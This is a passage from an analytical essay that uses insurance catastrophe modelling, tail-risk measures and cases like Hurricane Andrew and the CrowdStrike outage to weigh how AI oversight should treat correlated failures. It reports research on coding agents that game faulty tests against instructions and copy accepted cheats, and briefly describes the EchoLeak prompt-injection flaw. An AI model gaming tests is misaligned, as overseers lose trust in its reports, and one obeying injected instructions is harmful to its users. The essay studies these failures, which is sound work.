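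### The curve for the three kinds of use

The steps used for hurricanes also apply to the invented provider's three kinds of use. Chat causes about $1 million in losses every year. Company agents average 0.02 failures a year at $500 million each, and the research service averages 0.001 disasters a year at $10 billion each. Treating these events as independent gives the aggregate curve.

| Amount | Yearly chance of losing more | What could cause it |
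|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Nearly 100% | Chat alone |
| $100 million | About 2.1% | One agent failure or one research disaster |
| $1 billion | About 0.1% | A research disaster, or two agent failures in one year |
| $5 billion | About 0.1% | A research disaster |

The curve is shaped like a staircase. It drops from nearly 100% to 2.1% at about $1 million, stays level until $501 million (one agent failure plus the year's chat losses), then falls to about 0.1% and stays there until $10 billion. The occurrence curve is almost the same for large losses, because two large events in one year would be very unlikely. It differs for small losses, where chat failures do not show up at all because no single one costs more than $100.

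The 200-year loss is the point where the chance of losing more in a year falls to 0.5% or below. Here it is $501 million, of which $500 million comes from company agents and $1 million from chat. Research adds nothing because the yearly chance of a research disaster is only 0.1%, which is below the 0.5% threshold.

The tail average is the mean loss in the worst 0.5% of years. Research disasters make up 0.1 percentage points of that 0.5%, at about $10 billion each, and agent failures make up the other 0.4, at about $501 million each. The mean is therefore (0.1 × $10 billion + 0.4 × $501 million) ÷ 0.5, or about $2.4 billion, and research disasters account for about 83% of it.

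So the same provider, with the same figures, can divide its attention in four ways:

| Measure | Everyday chat | Company agents | Specialist research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss | 5% | 48% | 48% |
| 200-year loss | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Tail average, worst 0.5% of years | 0.04% | 17% | 83% |

Research would get none of the 1,000 review hours if they were allocated by the 200-year loss, and about 830 if they were allocated by the tail average. Both measures concern rare, large losses, and a provider could honestly describe either as a tail rule. "Focus on the tail" therefore does little to determine how the hours are divided until someone names the measure.

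The choice of cut-off matters just as much. On the same loss curve, the provider's 20-year loss is about $1 million and comes entirely from chat. Its 200-year loss comes almost entirely from agents, and its 2,000-year loss, about $10 billion, comes almost entirely from research.

### How a single cut-off hides the worst case

If a research disaster cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the provider's 200-year loss would still be $501 million, but its tail average would rise from $2.4 billion to about $20 billion.

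In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) criticized value at risk, a measure used in banking, for giving only the minimum loss in the worst cases. They thought it more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases, a tail average they called expected shortfall. Two portfolios can have the same value at risk and very different losses beyond it.

They also objected to how value at risk treats combined risks. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) had proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. In the version that Acerbi and Tasche use, a position that can never lose money has no positive risk, doubling a position doubles its risk, adding a guaranteed sum of cash reduces the risk by that sum, and the risk of a whole is never greater than the sum of the risks of its parts. Value at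 risk can violate the last property, which is called subadditivity.

Suppose ten providers each run a research service like this one, and their disasters are independent. Each service has a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster, so its 200-year loss is zero. But the chance that at least one of the ten will have a disaster is about 1%, so their combined 200-year loss is $10 billion. A regulator who added up the ten separate 200-year losses would get zero. Adding up the tail averages, at $2 billion per provider, would give $20 billion. The group's actual tail average is about $10 billion, so this sum would be too high, but it would still show the danger.

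Acerbi and Tasche's definition averages losses over exactly the chosen share of worst years, here 0.5%. The exact cutoff matters when many years can have a loss equal to the value at risk. In the three-use example, only some of the agent failures count towards the $2.4 billion. Averaging all years with losses at or above the value at risk would include every year with an agent failure, about 2.1% of years, and give only about $960 million.

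*Subadditivity re–examined* finds, from theory and simulations, that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. Verisk's regional figures fit this finding, because the regions' 100-year losses add up to more than the 100-year loss for the whole. The ten research services are a less typical case, because each one's entire risk lies beyond the cut-off. Even when value at risk is subadditive, it can stay the same when the worst case becomes ten times worse, so the first complaint still applies.

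The tail average also depends on a cut-off. If the provider used the worst 5% of years instead of the worst 0.5%, agents and research would each account for about half of the average. But research contributes to it whichever share the provider picks. That is a good reason to prefer the tail average to the 200-year loss when deciding what to monitor, provided the probabilities used to calculate it are at least roughly right.

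### How well people can check the models

Florida's legislature set up an expert commission in 1995 to judge hurricane models. Home insurers there rely on its findings to justify their rates and may not adjust the methods it accepts. According to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025), its standards cover how well a model reproduces losses from known hurricanes, how uncertain its output is, and how the developer used AI to build it. Specialists also visit the developer to inspect the model.

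These reviews can lead companies to revise their models. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that RMS withdrew a new hurricane model for adjustments after the commission's specialists said it would not meet the standards. But the commission examines trade secrets in closed meetings, so outsiders can't repeat the whole review. Five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant in November 2025, including those for experts in meteorology and statistics, although its team of visiting specialists still had people from both fields.

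Checking a model against known losses tests it much better for ordinary storms than for extreme ones. The US records in the actuarial article list deadly tropical cyclones from 1851 to 2010. Even 160 years of perfect records would have slightly less than an even chance of including at least one 250-year loss. Verisk's models cover the types of event that caused 94% of insured losses from 2016 to 2025, but that figure measures the models' scope, and a model that includes wildfire can still be very inaccurate about it.

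Vendors keep much of their work secret, which makes rival models hard to compare, but successive versions of one model give some idea of the uncertainty. Insurance Journal (2011) reported on an RMS update that lowered the estimated wind risk in some coastal areas, such as Miami-Dade, and raised it inland around Orlando. The estimates changed because the modellers had learned more about how storms weaken over land. An official at Florida's state hurricane fund called the model "very sound" but expected a big change from the year before.

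A later RMS update raised modeled losses, and Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, found that the increase for insurers' own portfolios tended to be larger than RMS had indicated. RMS had assumed that a growing share of the industry's buildings were new and well built, but most insurers' portfolios had not changed in that way.

Verisk's estimate of the average annual global loss also rose, from $87 billion in 2021 to $171 billion in 2026, and its estimate of the 100-year loss rose from $285 billion to $477 billion. Growth in property values of 7% a year for five years explains an increase of about 40%, but the average nearly doubled. Much of the rest presumably comes from new and revised models, including a fuller allowance for demand surge and a changed view of the climate. If these changes are all improvements, the figures insurers were using in 2021 were too low.

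Actual losses averaged $139 billion a year over the past five years, after adjustment for inflation and growth, which is below Verisk's estimate. We would expect this gap if the model overestimates losses, but also if it is correct and the five years did not include an extreme catastrophe. Many users cannot tell which explanation is right. *Cat losses topped $100 billion six years running. Who checks the models?* (Green, 2026) reports that insurers and brokers still depend on third parties to explain the models' results.

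### What carries over to AI

An AI provider can build a similar event catalogue by listing failures and misuses that have never happened and giving each a rate and a range of losses. It can also look for combinations that it would not find in its incident records. This would help counter the streetlight effect, because the catalogue need not be limited to what the available logs contain.

The idea of exposure also applies to company agents, where it would include which customers use a model, what its agents can change or delete, and how much damage they could do before someone stopped them. A provider could collect much of this information in advance, though it will often know less about a customer's systems than an insurer knows about a house.

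Accumulation may be the most useful idea to borrow from catastrophe models. An insurer adds up everything that one storm could hit, even if each policy looks safe on its own. An AI provider could likewise add up everything that depends on one model version or one safeguard. The company agents' $500 million loss is already a total of this kind.

The hazard model is harder to replace. Physics links the wind at neighbouring addresses, so a modeller can simulate an unprecedented storm and still have a fair idea of where it would do damage. An AI provider has no comparable way to predict how a flaw in one customer's work will appear in another's, or how often a dangerous answer from a research service would lead to a disaster. Modelling is possible without a storm's physics, and Verisk models human-caused events such as terrorism and riots. But these models depend more on judgement, partly because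 attackers can adapt to defences.

AI also lacks the loss records used to build damage functions. Engineers can test a roof in a laboratory and compare the result with decades of insurance claims, but no such claims exist for most kinds of severe AI failure. This gap is hard to see in the three-use table because the table reduces events, hazard, exposure and vulnerability to two invented numbers for each kind of use, the chance of harm per run and the size of the loss.

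The ranking depends heavily on those numbers. If research disasters were six times as likely as in the table, the provider's 200-year loss would rise from $501 million to $10 billion. If they were 50 times less likely, research's share of the tail average would fall from 83% to about 7%. An error of that size is quite possible, since the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by about as much on average, even though they concerned a much simpler quantity.

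## What did insurers learn from losses that arrived together?

An insurer usually becomes safer as it sells more policies. A company that insures 10,000 houses can predict fairly well how many will catch fire this year, even though it can't predict which ones. This works only if the fires are mostly unrelated. A hurricane damages thousands of houses on the same night, so every extra policy in its path adds to the insurer's risk.

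### Why volume stops helping

If each of 10,000 policies has a 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer expects 100 claims. The standard deviation measures how far the actual number tends to stray from 100. It depends on the correlation between policies, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together.

Call the standard deviation of one loss s, the correlation between any two losses r, and the number of policies n. The variance of the total, which is its standard deviation squared, has two parts. The policies' own variances add up to n × s². Each policy also shares some variation with the other n − 1, which adds n × (n − 1) × r × s². Together,

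variance of the total = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With a 1% chance of a claim on each policy, s² is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, and the insurer expects 100 claims whatever r is. If the policies are independent, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation is about 10 claims. If r is 0.1, the variance is about 1,000 times as large and the standard deviation is about 315 claims.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, r = 0.1 |
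|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 315 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 31,500 |

When policies are independent, the standard deviation of total claims falls from 100% of expected claims to 1% as the insurer sells more policies. With a correlation of 0.1 between policies, it stays above three times expected claims, however many policies the insurer sells. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would double the variance for 10,000 policies because there are so many pairs of policies, and an insurer could hardly detect a correlation that small in its records.

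The standard deviation does not show what a bad year looks like. For example, the same figures would fit about 68 claims in 99 years out of 100 and about 3,230 in the other year, when a storm hits, which still averages 100. An insurer that charged enough to cover 100 claims a year would seem to be doing very well until the storm, and it would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. Suppose it kept enough money for 130 claims. If the policies were independent, claims would exceed that number only about once in 600 years. In the storm year, the insurer would face about 25 times as many claims as it could pay.

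### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers $15.5 billion. Karen Clark, who founded the first catastrophe modelling company, recalls in Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that insurers had previously estimated possible losses with rough rules based on premiums. Reinsurers asked their clients only for premiums by state and type of insurance, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2012). These figures measured the volume of business but did not show whether a client's Florida houses were spread across the state or concentrated in a few Miami suburbs.

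Insurers had once stuck pins in maps to avoid insuring too many buildings that a single fire could destroy, and later did the same for windstorms, according to Churney and Ma (2012) of the modelling company AIR Worldwide. Pinning was slow and disasters were few, so most companies had given up the maps by the 1960s and 1970s, and many relied on past claims instead. No disaster anywhere had cost insurers more than $1 billion until Hurricane Hugo in 1989. The population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% between 1970 and 1990, so the old claims dated from when far fewer people lived there.

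*Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) quotes a rating agency as saying that many weather experts thought the worst possible US hurricane would cost insurers less than $10 billion. Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, Clark's company estimated that the cost could reach $13 billion and faxed the figure to clients. Their reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage", one of the company's executives told Business Insurance (2012). The final cost was about a fifth higher than the estimate.

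The model had done well, but this tested only part of it. The storm had already arrived, so the estimate depended on the wind, the buildings and the damage, not on how often such storms occur. Clark thought such storms were common enough to plan for, and wrote three months later in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (1992) that Andrew was far from the worst possible storm and that its damage should have surprised nobody in the business.

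Lecomte and Gahagan count nine insurers that failed as a direct result. Together they had about $43 million in surplus (assets minus liabilities) and left more than $400 million in unpaid claims. Florida's guaranty fund paid the claims of failed insurers by charging the surviving ones, and this charge made a tenth company insolvent. Churney and Ma instead count 11 failures, and Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites a count of at least 16 over 1992 and 1993.

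Size did not protect the largest companies either. *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*, from the United Nations climate panel (IPCC), reports that State Farm's home insurance company lost $4 billion and had to be rescued by its parent. Allstate paid out $1.9 billion, $500 million more than all the profits it had made in Florida in 53 years. Those profits had presumably looked like good evidence that the business was sound.

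Afterwards, reinsurers asked for details of the insured buildings, and catastrophe models, with their exceedance curves, became standard. Rating agencies required insurers to report estimated catastrophe losses. Churney and Ma point out that only three very small Florida insurers failed after the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005. Their company sells catastrophe models, and there are other possible explanations for the small number of failures. Florida had set up a fund to share hurricane losses, and most of the damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 came from storm surge and flooding, which ordinary home insurance usually excludes.

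Insurers' exposure kept growing even as models improved. *When Andrew Returns* reports modellers' estimates that a repeat of Hurricane Andrew would now cost insurers $70 billion to $100 billion on the same track, and more than $200 billion if it passed 50 miles further north.

### Terrorism cover after 2001

The attacks of September 11, 2001 showed that one event could cause losses across types of insurance that companies had managed separately, a risk that a pin map of buildings doesn't show. Claims arrived under property, business interruption, aviation, liability, workers' compensation and life policies at once, and they cost insurers more than $30 billion. Most commercial policies had covered terrorism without a separate charge, so insurers had collected almost nothing for the risk.

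Reinsurers paid a large part of the insured losses from the September 11 attacks. When their contracts came up for renewal, many at the start of 2002, they excluded terrorism or offered very little cover for it. Insurers that could no longer pass the risk on asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too, and most states agreed. Insurers had few past attacks to learn from, and an attacker, unlike a storm, can choose the target where an attack would do the most damage.

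Cover became widely available again after Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002. The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and in return the government shares the cost of a large attack. Under the terms that Congress renewed in 2019, an insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest if losses across the industry exceed $200 million, and the Act caps the total at $100 billion a year.

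For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the other $400 million. It charges insurers nothing in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on commercial policies.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and disrupting banks and hospitals. Five days later, Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Healthcare, finance and air travel accounted for nearly three quarters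 of the total, according to Parametrix's breakdown by sector in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, expected cyber policies to cover at most 10% to 20% of this loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It said coverage was low because companies had agreed to bear large first losses themselves and their policies had low limits. Gorelick (2024) reported that other firms also estimated that most of the damage was uninsured. Under a hypothetical policy with a $10 million deductible and a $50 million limit, a manufacturer with the average $6 million loss would get nothing, while an airline that lost $143 million would get $50 million.

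The rating agency Fitch expected the insurance industry to avoid any major financial impact (Cohn, 2024, *Fortune 500 Firms To See $5.4 Billion In CrowdStrike Losses*), so for insurers this was a fairly small event. But at least $4.3 billion of the loss stayed with the companies that had used the software, and the estimate excludes smaller businesses and most of the world. Anyone using insurance claims to decide which failures deserve attention would have greatly underrated this one.

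Spreading policies across regions, the usual defence against hurricanes, would not have helped much, because the update reached every region at once. It affected every airline in the Fortune 500. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) suggests that insurers should spread their business across industries that rely on different service providers. To do that, an insurer must know which software its customers use, much as reinsurers in 1992 needed to know where the houses were.

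### Who ends up with the loss

Insurers have several ways to protect themselves from losses that arrive together, and most of them move the loss to someone else.

An accumulation limit is the most that an insurer is willing to lose in one event. Once the insurer has covered, say, $50 million of property in a district, it turns away the next customer there, even if the house is sound and the premium is good. After Hurricane Andrew, 39 insurers told Florida that they planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 policies. The state banned these cancellations and non-renewals for a time, then let each company drop only a small share of its policies a year. Lecomte and Gahagan think the restriction also discouraged new insurers from entering the state, since they might not be able to leave.

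Insurers can exclude a cause of loss from a policy, as they did with terrorism and as some have begun to do with AI. The exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the risk with the customer.

Reinsurance spreads losses more widely. A hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan are almost independent, so a reinsurer that covers both can benefit from volume in a way that an insurer covering only Florida cannot. But reinsurance may be hardest to buy when insurers most need it. After Hurricane Andrew, many found it scarce or too expensive.

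Public backstops also spread a loss over time, because a government can borrow after a disaster and collect the money to repay the debt over years. Florida created its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993. By the end of 1997, the fund had about $2 billion in cash and could borrow an estimated $6 billion more, which it would repay from charges on insurers. The fund bases each insurer's premium on the location and construction of the buildings that insurer covers.

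Florida also had an insurer of last resort for homeowners who could not get cover elsewhere, and divided that insurer's deficits among other companies by market share, a kind of volume rule. A company that insured few coastal houses paid as much as an equally large one that insured many. Lecomte and Gahagan say such charges made insurers reluctant to grow in the state.

Florida also adopted a stricter building code after Andrew, and unlike these arrangements, the code can prevent damage to houses. Oversight of AI is closer to a building code than to reinsurance because its purpose is to prevent or reduce losses.

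### What investors charge for a rare loss

The shortage of reinsurance after Andrew encouraged insurers to seek money from other investors, partly through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up, say, $100 million, which the insurer can keep if a specified disaster happens. Otherwise the investors get their money back when the bond ends. In the meantime they earn ordinary interest plus a payment for the risk, called the spread.

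If the investors have a 2% chance of losing everything in a year, their expected loss is $2 million, or 2% of the bond. Investors who cared only about the average would accept a spread of 2%, but actual investors demand more. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss.

Bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026 had an average spread of 6.63%, or 2.29 times their expected loss, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The multiple was 3.14 a year earlier and 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023. Artemis reported at the time that the full-year average for 2023, 4.54, was the highest in more than 20 years. Spreads have continued to fall, and in October 2026 they were at their lowest since 2017, according to Evans' *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (2026).

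Investors charge more for risks they understand less. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* puts the average multiple for bonds against cyber disasters at 6.49 in late 2025, compared with 2.44 across the market. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports that multiples on the insurer Beazley's bonds fell from between 10.5 and 11.3 in 2024 to between 5.1 and 8.5. The rating agency AM Best thinks the drop may be partly because Beazley and another insurer, Chubb, told investors more about their business and how they modelled it.

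Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, studied 115 bonds issued between 1998 and 2008 and found that a straight line describes the prices well. For US wind,

spread = 3.33% + 2.40 × expected loss.

For European wind, the fixed part was only 1.61%, while the multiplier was almost the same, at 2.49. They interpret the fixed part as the return investors want for putting capital at risk. It is higher for US wind because investors already have so much money exposed to American hurricanes that another such bond adds to their losses in their worst year. They conjecture that the multiplier exists because investors do not fully trust the modelled expected loss.

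| Expected loss a year | Spread, US wind | Multiple | Spread, European wind | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 9.1 | 2.9% | 5.7 |
| 1% | 5.7% | 5.7 | 4.1% | 4.1 |
| 5% | 15.3% | 3.1 | 14.1% | 2.8 |

Bonds covering rarer losses are priced at a higher multiple of expected loss, because the investor must put up the full amount however unlikely the disaster is. In the invented example, company agents and the research service each have an expected loss of $10 million a year. At the US wind prices, a bond covering the agents' $500 million loss, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, would cost about $41 million a year. A bond covering the $10 billion research disaster, which has a 0.1% chance, would cost about $357 million a year, nearly nine times as much.

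If the provider divided its 1,000 hours of review in proportion to these prices, counting chat at its expected loss of $1 million, research would get about 900 hours, the agents about 100 and chat two or three. Dividing the hours by tail average gave a similar result, with about 830 for research. But this calculation applies a formula for old hurricane bonds to a very different kind of risk. A $10 billion bond would also equal about 15% of the catastrophe bond market, so investors might not buy it at such a price.

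The multiple also depends on how much capital investors want to place. It fell by half between mid-2023 and mid-2026, although the danger from hurricanes did not. An AM Best director estimated that the supply of reinsurance capital exceeded demand by more than 25%, according to *Catastrophe Bond Issuance Hits Record $17.3 Billion in First Half* (2026). Willard (2026) reports in *As cat bond loss multiples tighten* that the agency has since urged investors to be more selective. The bonds are therefore good evidence that people with their own money at stake count a rare, large loss as worse than its average cost, but poor evidence of how much worse an AI overseer should count it.

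### Fear of ruin and harm to society

It is also questionable whether an overseer should copy investors. An insurer that runs out of money cannot earn it back in the good years, so it has reason to fear a single huge loss. Society is harder to ruin. If 340 million Americans shared a $10 billion loss, each would pay about $30, and they would have little reason to care whether they paid that once in a thousand years or a few cents every year. On this view, oversight should follow expected loss, and the agents and the research service should get equal shares.

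When enough people share a financial loss, I see no good answer to this objection, and the extra weight investors put on rare, severe losses should mostly be left out.

 

But a company that fears ruin can also give the tail too little weight, because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. The nine insurers that Andrew bankrupted had $43 million between them, so other people bore the rest of the $400 million. If the invented provider were worth $2 billion, a $10 billion research disaster would cost its owners only $2 billion. Their expected loss would be $2 million a year from research and $10 million from the agents, so they would have reason to give the agents five times as much attention. An overseer acting for society would have to give the tail more weight than these owners do just to account for the full expected loss.

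Some losses also do more harm when they arrive together. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 200 badly injured people at a time, and 2% of patients die with treatment and 20% without it. If 1,000 people are injured at different times over a year, about 20 die, but if they are all injured on the same day, about 164 die. Hurricane Andrew similarly overwhelmed the insurance system people relied on to recover. Florida law cancelled the failed insurers' policies within 30 days, and most other companies would not insure a damaged house, so people lost their cover when they most needed it. At least 50,000 people moved away permanently.

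An overseer can include this extra harm in the size of the loss, which gives rare disasters more weight in the expected loss without a separate allowance for fear. Also applying an investor's multiple would count some of the harm twice.

Irreversibility alone cannot make 1,000 deaths in one disaster worse than 1,000 separate deaths, because every death is irreversible. It matters more when a loss destroys the ability to recover. Miami could rebuild after Hurricane Andrew because builders, insurers and taxpayers elsewhere were unharmed. Every arrangement for sharing losses depends on somebody outside the disaster who can help. A catastrophe that reached everyone would leave nobody to help and no later good years to make up for the loss.

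## Do AI failures arrive together?

A hurricane can damage many houses at once because they stand near one another. AI systems in different countries can also fail together, but an insurer or overseer has to find out what they have in common. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration arises when many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure. Correlation arises when systems from different suppliers fail alike because they have similar data, design or decision logic. Asking customers which provider they use can help an insurer find concentration, but it would not reveal correlation.

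### How one cause can reach many users

If a thousand companies use one model, they all share its weaknesses, and an update can give them all a new weakness on the same day. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 spread this way, though central control also let the company restore the old version for everyone at once.

Companies can also depend on the same tools and suppliers. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* lists model providers, datasets, cloud platforms, integrators and updates among the things an AI system may rely on. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. The attack worked without the user clicking on anything. A flaw like this exposes every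 company that uses the product.

These failures cause harm at different speeds. A bad update can harm everyone who uses the system within hours, while an attacker may need weeks to work through the companies that share a weakness. If several models judge job applicants with the same slight bias, the lawsuits could take years. An insurer eventually pays for all of these losses, but the slow ones give an overseer time to notice the pattern and step in.

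### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If rival models made unrelated mistakes, companies could protect themselves by using several providers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. Their largest dataset contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two good models agree most of the time just by being right.

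When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company.

Some wrong answers tempt people as well as models, so even people's errors would overlap more than random guessing predicts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people instead. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, though on different questions.

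Extra opinions add little when their errors are highly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, errors in one dataset correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula for correlated insurance policies, averaging 30 answers from one model would leave 91% of the variance of a single answer's error. Averaging one answer from each of 30 models would leave about 60%, and averaging 30 answers with independent errors would leave 3%.

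The results depend heavily on the task and the models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models on 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. In the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download). So a company that switches from one leading provider to another may reduce shared failures less than it expects.

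For disasters, the important quantity is how often all the models fail at once, and pairwise correlations don't determine it. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and any two fail together on a quarter, as independent models would. All three could fail together on anywhere from none of the questions to a quarter of them.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. They all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. Question format also made a large difference. When Chen gave models 79 science questions with multiple-choice options, every question was answered correctly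 by at least one model. Without the options, every model failed on 10 of them. Most real work has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together.

All these studies measure wrong answers on tests, which cause no loss even when every model fails. They are better evidence about whether one model can check another than about whether losses arrive together. That still matters for oversight, because providers use models as monitors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A vote among several models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. For 98% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

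In one simulated market, similar behaviour among AI models was useful or dangerous depending on whether their shared information was right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely. But when the researchers gave every model the same false commentary, which said that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors grew with the models' share, to between five and seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so this was partly a test of obedience, and the researchers ran each setting only three times.

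### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program contained a mistake, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by making the program return the wrong answer that the test required.

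When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Someone who had tested the agents only individually would expect about one to cheat in a team of 16, but if all 16 had seen an accepted cheat, about 15 would cheat.

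In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already labelled as accepted.

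Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% where honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended a good deal on the task.

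The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The experiments are strong evidence that failures among cooperating agents are not independent, but weak evidence about how often a chain of failures starts in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Every task also had a faulty test that no honest program could pass.

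### How insurers have reacted

Since 2025, several insurers have asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. According to Leung and colleagues, W. R. Berkley filed an "absolute" AI exclusion in late 2025 for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the management of other people's money. AIG, Great American and at least three others filed their own exclusions in 2025 and 2026. Verisk also writes standard policy forms, and since January 2026 it has offered three that exclude generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains what they remove:

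| Form | What it removes if generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, from general liability cover |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from cover for products and completed work |

A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers used these forms until policies came up for renewal. Cueto cites an August 2026 Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI. An insurer may also exclude AI because it doesn't know how to price a single AI claim, so an exclusion doesn't prove that it fears simultaneous losses.

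Leung and colleagues report an argument by Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but cannot easily price a provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". If an AI failure costs one company $400 million, an insurer can cap its payout in the policy and share the claim with reinsurers. If a flaw in a popular model costs 10,000 companies $5 million each at once, every claim is much smaller, but the total is $50 billion.

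Policy limits do not solve the problem of many customers claiming at once, because they cap the size of each claim but not the number of claims. Armilla, a company that sells AI liability cover, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. If 1,000 customers had that limit and one failure exhausted all their policies, the insurers backing those policies would owe $25 billion.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries at once, and that such losses are hard to model with existing methods (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, wrote with Armilla of "inherent correlation across seemingly diverse portfolios", according to Asia Insurance Review. Aon repeated its concern in November 2026 (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures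 could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

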